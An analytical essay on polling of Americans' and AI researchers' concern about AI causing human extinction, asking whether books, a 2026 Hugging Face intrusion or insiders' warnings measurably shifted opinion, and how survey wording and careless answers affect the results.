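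Most of the later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin for the difference between two such polls is about 5.5 points, because both results could be off. The fall and the recovery are therefore probably real, but the 2-point rise after June 2025 could easily be due to chance.

The question's place in the survey also changed. According to YouGov, it was the third of three questions in early April 2023. In April 2026 it came after dozens of others, including questions about deepfakes, surveillance and job losses, which may have made some respondents gloomier. If so, concern in 2026 would have been slightly lower with the original order.

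Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the yearly shares who were more concerned as 37, 38, 52, 51, 50 and 52 percent. Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In those months millions of people first used ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, Hinton left Google and the extinction statement came out. Yearly polls can't separate the effects of these events. No later book, film or podcast has been followed by a comparable rise in Pew's figures, although Pew's question isn't about extinction.

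### Before and after the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* between YouGov's June 2025 and April 2026 polls. Concern about extinction rose 9 points in total, but 7 of those points came before the book was published. Answers to other questions that YouGov repeated followed the same pattern.

| YouGov question | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
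| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | 40% | 47% | 46% |
| Very concerned about deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Very concerned about dependence on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Very concerned about loss of creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% |

All six figures rose by 5 to 7 points in the spring of 2025, and none changed by more than 2 points over the next nine months. The rise more likely came from people becoming more negative about AI in general than from a popular work such as *AI 2027*, which came out that April, or Hinton's June interview on The Diary Of A CEO. Worry about face-to-face contact rose almost as much as fear of extinction, and it's hard to see why a story about AI killing almost everyone would have caused that.

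The March sample might, by chance, have been unusually relaxed about AI, which would have lowered all six figures. But YouGov had found similarly low figures in December 2024, when 36 percent were concerned about extinction and 34 percent expected negative effects on society.

Quinnipiac found a larger change. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out during that period, but so did a lot of news about work. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent over the same period. The book is about extinction, so fear about jobs is a more natural explanation for worry about daily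 life.

The book may have persuaded many of its readers even though polls showed no clear rise in concern after it came out. Suppose a million American adults read it, and one in five became newly concerned about extinction. Those 200,000 people would be less than a tenth of a percent of the roughly 270 million adults in the country. A poll of 1,100 people would include about four readers. Even if all million readers had become newly concerned, the national figure would have risen by only 0.4 percentage points.

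The polls are evidence against the larger claim that the book and its publicity shifted national opinion by several points within six months. Raising the national figure by 4 points would have required persuading nearly 11 million people who were not already worried. Interviews and news coverage could reach that many, but YouGov's figures show little sign that they had this effect by April.

### From the July intrusion to the September warnings

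The next events, beginning with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, were much better known. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 percent. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Altman and Musk supported the idea.

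Politico's poll began the next day, so it measured opinion when the subject was most prominent. It found that 17 percent thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. These figures are high, but Public First had no earlier result from the same question to compare them with, and neither did Quinnipiac for its 73 percent.

Two other questions have earlier results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society. In August, after the Hugging Face attack but before the September warnings, 36 percent thought so. With 1,277 respondents in September and a similar number in August, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 4 points.

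In September, 53 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March. Opinion had not clearly changed over six months that included the hack, the resignation and the essay. Both questions are about general harm, though, so someone who came to fear extinction that September might still expect chatbots to be useful in the meantime and give the same answer as before.

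YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best evidence of a change in concern about extinction specifically. From 2023 to 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise alone would raise the national figure by almost 5 points. Yet the national figure was 1 point lower in April 2026 than in April 2023. So either much of the liberals' rise came after April 2026, when the intrusion and the insiders' warnings could have contributed, or other groups had become less worried. YouGov's comparison covers three years, so it can't show which event liberals were responding to.

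Liberals became more worried while conservatives did not, so the events alone probably did not cause the change. An argument in a book or an account of a cyberattack is the same for readers of any party, although they may hear it from different sources. Liberals may instead have followed politicians they trust, since Sanders endorsed the warnings while Trump dismissed them. They may also distrust the technology billionaires who have supported Trump.

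Other September polls found this divide on some questions but not others. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. But The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that in the Politico poll, 17 percent of both Harris and Trump voters thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity. The two groups differed more over a pause, which 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters favored.

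### What the timing can show

News about insiders reaches far more people than a book does. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which would be about 186 million adults. To raise national concern by one percentage point, the news would have to persuade about 2.7 million people, or one in 69 of those who followed it. A book with a million readers could not do this through its readers alone, even if it persuaded all of them.

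This makes it more plausible that incidents and insider warnings could change national poll results, but it doesn't show that they did. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Some people who followed the news may therefore have become more suspicious of the companies without becoming more afraid of AI.

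The events also came too close together for polls to measure their effects separately. A poll in late September measures the combined effect of the intrusion, the resignation, the essay, the politicians' reactions and everything else that happened that summer. Even Reuters/Ipsos, which polled in both August and September, can't separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of Amodei's essay four days later.

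Researchers could learn more from a survey that was already under way when Coxon resigned. If one ran from 5 to 11 September, they could compare people who answered just before the resignation with those who answered just after. Both groups would have lived through the same summer, so a sudden difference between them would be hard to attribute to anything but the resignation and its coverage. The researchers would have to check that the groups were otherwise similar, because people who answer on the first day are often easier to reach than those who answer later. This method would work much less well for a book, because people buy and read it over months.

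Polls could also miss a slower effect of books. If a book persuades a young researcher who joins an AI company and resigns with a public warning ten years later, any change in the polls will come after the resignation. A pollster would credit the insider, although the public might never have heard the warning without the book. The polls don't show whether Coxon was such a case.

### Surveys of AI researchers

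In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5 percent each time. *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible*, *The Precipice* and ChatGPT all came out between the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

Researchers changed their minds more about timing. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2060 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date had moved up to 2047. Unlike Bengio, the typical researcher seems to have come to expect this sooner without becoming more worried about the outcome.

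The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was again 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent. A few high answers can produce a gap of this size. If five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 percent, for example, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2. Either figure can mislead when quoted alone, because the mean is about three times the typical researcher's answer and the median hides a minority who think disaster quite likely.

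The wording of a question affects experts' answers as well as the public's. AI Impacts asked other participants, chosen at random, how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction. Their median answer was 10 percent, higher than the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though losing control is only one such route. The more specific question probably made people think of a mechanism they would otherwise have overlooked.

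Some researchers may also have changed their views in opposite directions, leaving the median stable. AI Impacts drew a new sample for each survey, so the results cannot show how individuals' views changed. Most of the researchers it invited did not take part, and those interested in the future of AI may have been more likely to answer.

AI Impacts ran a further survey wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, the same month as the warnings from Anthropic. The participants had therefore not seen those warnings when they answered, which was nine months before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book and 19 months before the Hugging Face attack. The wave can serve as the "before" measurement for all these events, but AI Impacts would need to ask the same questions again to learn how researchers reacted.

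### Expecting extinction and ranking it low

In The Argument's survey, 27 percent of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. 25 percent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves only about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. Roughly 4 percent ranked AI in their top two without expecting extinction, presumably for other reasons, such as jobs.

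The headline of Jain's article overstates the result by saying these voters "don't care". People could choose only two issues, and someone who can't pay for food or medicine has good reason to name those problems first. A voter who ranked AI third would be counted the same as one who ranked it twentieth. The survey also predates the Hugging Face attack, so AI may have become more salient since.

Rethink Priorities got a similar result in 2023 with a different method. It asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. Seventy-two percent worried little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot or more. Worry was linked more closely to the belief that AI would do net harm than to the belief that it would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to picture than human extinction, and that people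 may feel more able to do something about it.

Later surveys also suggest that people's own jobs worry them more. Job loss was the leading fear in a survey of 51,993 people that YouGov ran for Anthropic in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press for its October 2026 poll story that driverless trucks were his main concern. He also recalled robots killing everybody in *The Terminator*, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

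His remark may partly explain the gap between how much people fear AI and how high a priority they give it. Someone who thinks nothing can be done about AI has little reason to base their vote on it, however frightened they are. A campaigner would do better to persuade them that a law could help than to convince them that catastrophe is more likely.

Jain compares AI with abortion in 2022. Polls had long shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. On this view, many people already think AI is dangerous, and an event could quickly turn that opinion into a voting issue. The comparison is imperfect because the court's decision immediately changed people's legal rights, whereas most Americans felt no direct effect from the attack on Hugging Face.

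### Worried people who use chatbots

More Americans are using AI, even though many say they distrust it. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51 percent had used AI tools for research, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Eighty percent were concerned about AI, and only 21 percent said they could trust it most of the time. YouGov found that the share using AI tools at least weekly rose from 32 percent in June 2025 to 37 percent in April 2026, while concern about extinction stayed about the same.

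Someone who worries about superintelligence but uses ChatGPT isn't necessarily a hypocrite. Giving it up would have almost no effect on whether a company builds a superintelligence, just as one person who stops flying has almost no effect on the climate, and she would bear all the inconvenience. The warnings are also mostly about future systems, and a person can think that today's chatbots are safe and that their successors might not be. Researchers who work on AI safety use chatbots too.

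Chatbot use is therefore a poor test of whether people believe what they tell pollsters. A better test would be whether they support a policy that has drawbacks. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but respondents lose nothing by saying so. A pollster could ask how much more they would pay each month for services from a company that met the standards.

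### Held beliefs or survey answers?

People sometimes form an opinion only because a pollster has asked for one. In an experiment from around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Rethink Priorities says its own questions on AI may also produce "pseudo-opinions". Many people may never have estimated AI's chance of ending humanity before someone asked.

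Several findings suggest that people lack firm views about the risk of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, the wording of the question greatly changed the answers. YouGov once asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In April 2026, YouGov found 45 percent for AI. The difference is within the margin of error, but AI is only one technology, so if people had settled views about everything that could destroy humanity, the broader question should have produced a clearly higher figure.

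Careless answers probably inflate the most extreme results. In 2022, Pew tested an online survey that anyone could join, and 12 percent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Public First's poll for Politico was also online. If 3 percent of its respondents clicked without reading, and a quarter of them chose "almost certain", that would account for about 1 of the 17 points.

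The remaining 16 points would still represent about 43 million adults. Some of them may have answered "almost certain" to express strong disapproval of AI, a form of the response substitution that Graham and Coppock described. The question asked whether AI would "eventually" destroy humanity, so others may have meant their answer but expect this to happen in several centuries.

There is also evidence that people's answers reflect real opinions. Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause on some AI research, a pattern that random answers would not produce. The share of adults nationally who told YouGov they were concerned has stayed between 36 and 46 percent over three years. In late 2024, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent of all adults.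 Knowing more about AI did not seem to remove the concern, although worried people may also have read more about AI or been readier to call themselves knowledgeable.

Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent, twice the 9 percent who said so themselves. Some people may have hidden their own fear to avoid seeming unhinged, or people may have overestimated how worried others were, as the concerned experts in the forecasting tournament also did.

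Most national polls use a new sample each time, so they can't show whether the same people stay worried. YouGov draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could ask some of its April 2026 respondents again. If most of the 18 percent who were very concerned gave the same answer a year later, they probably held that view before YouGov first asked.
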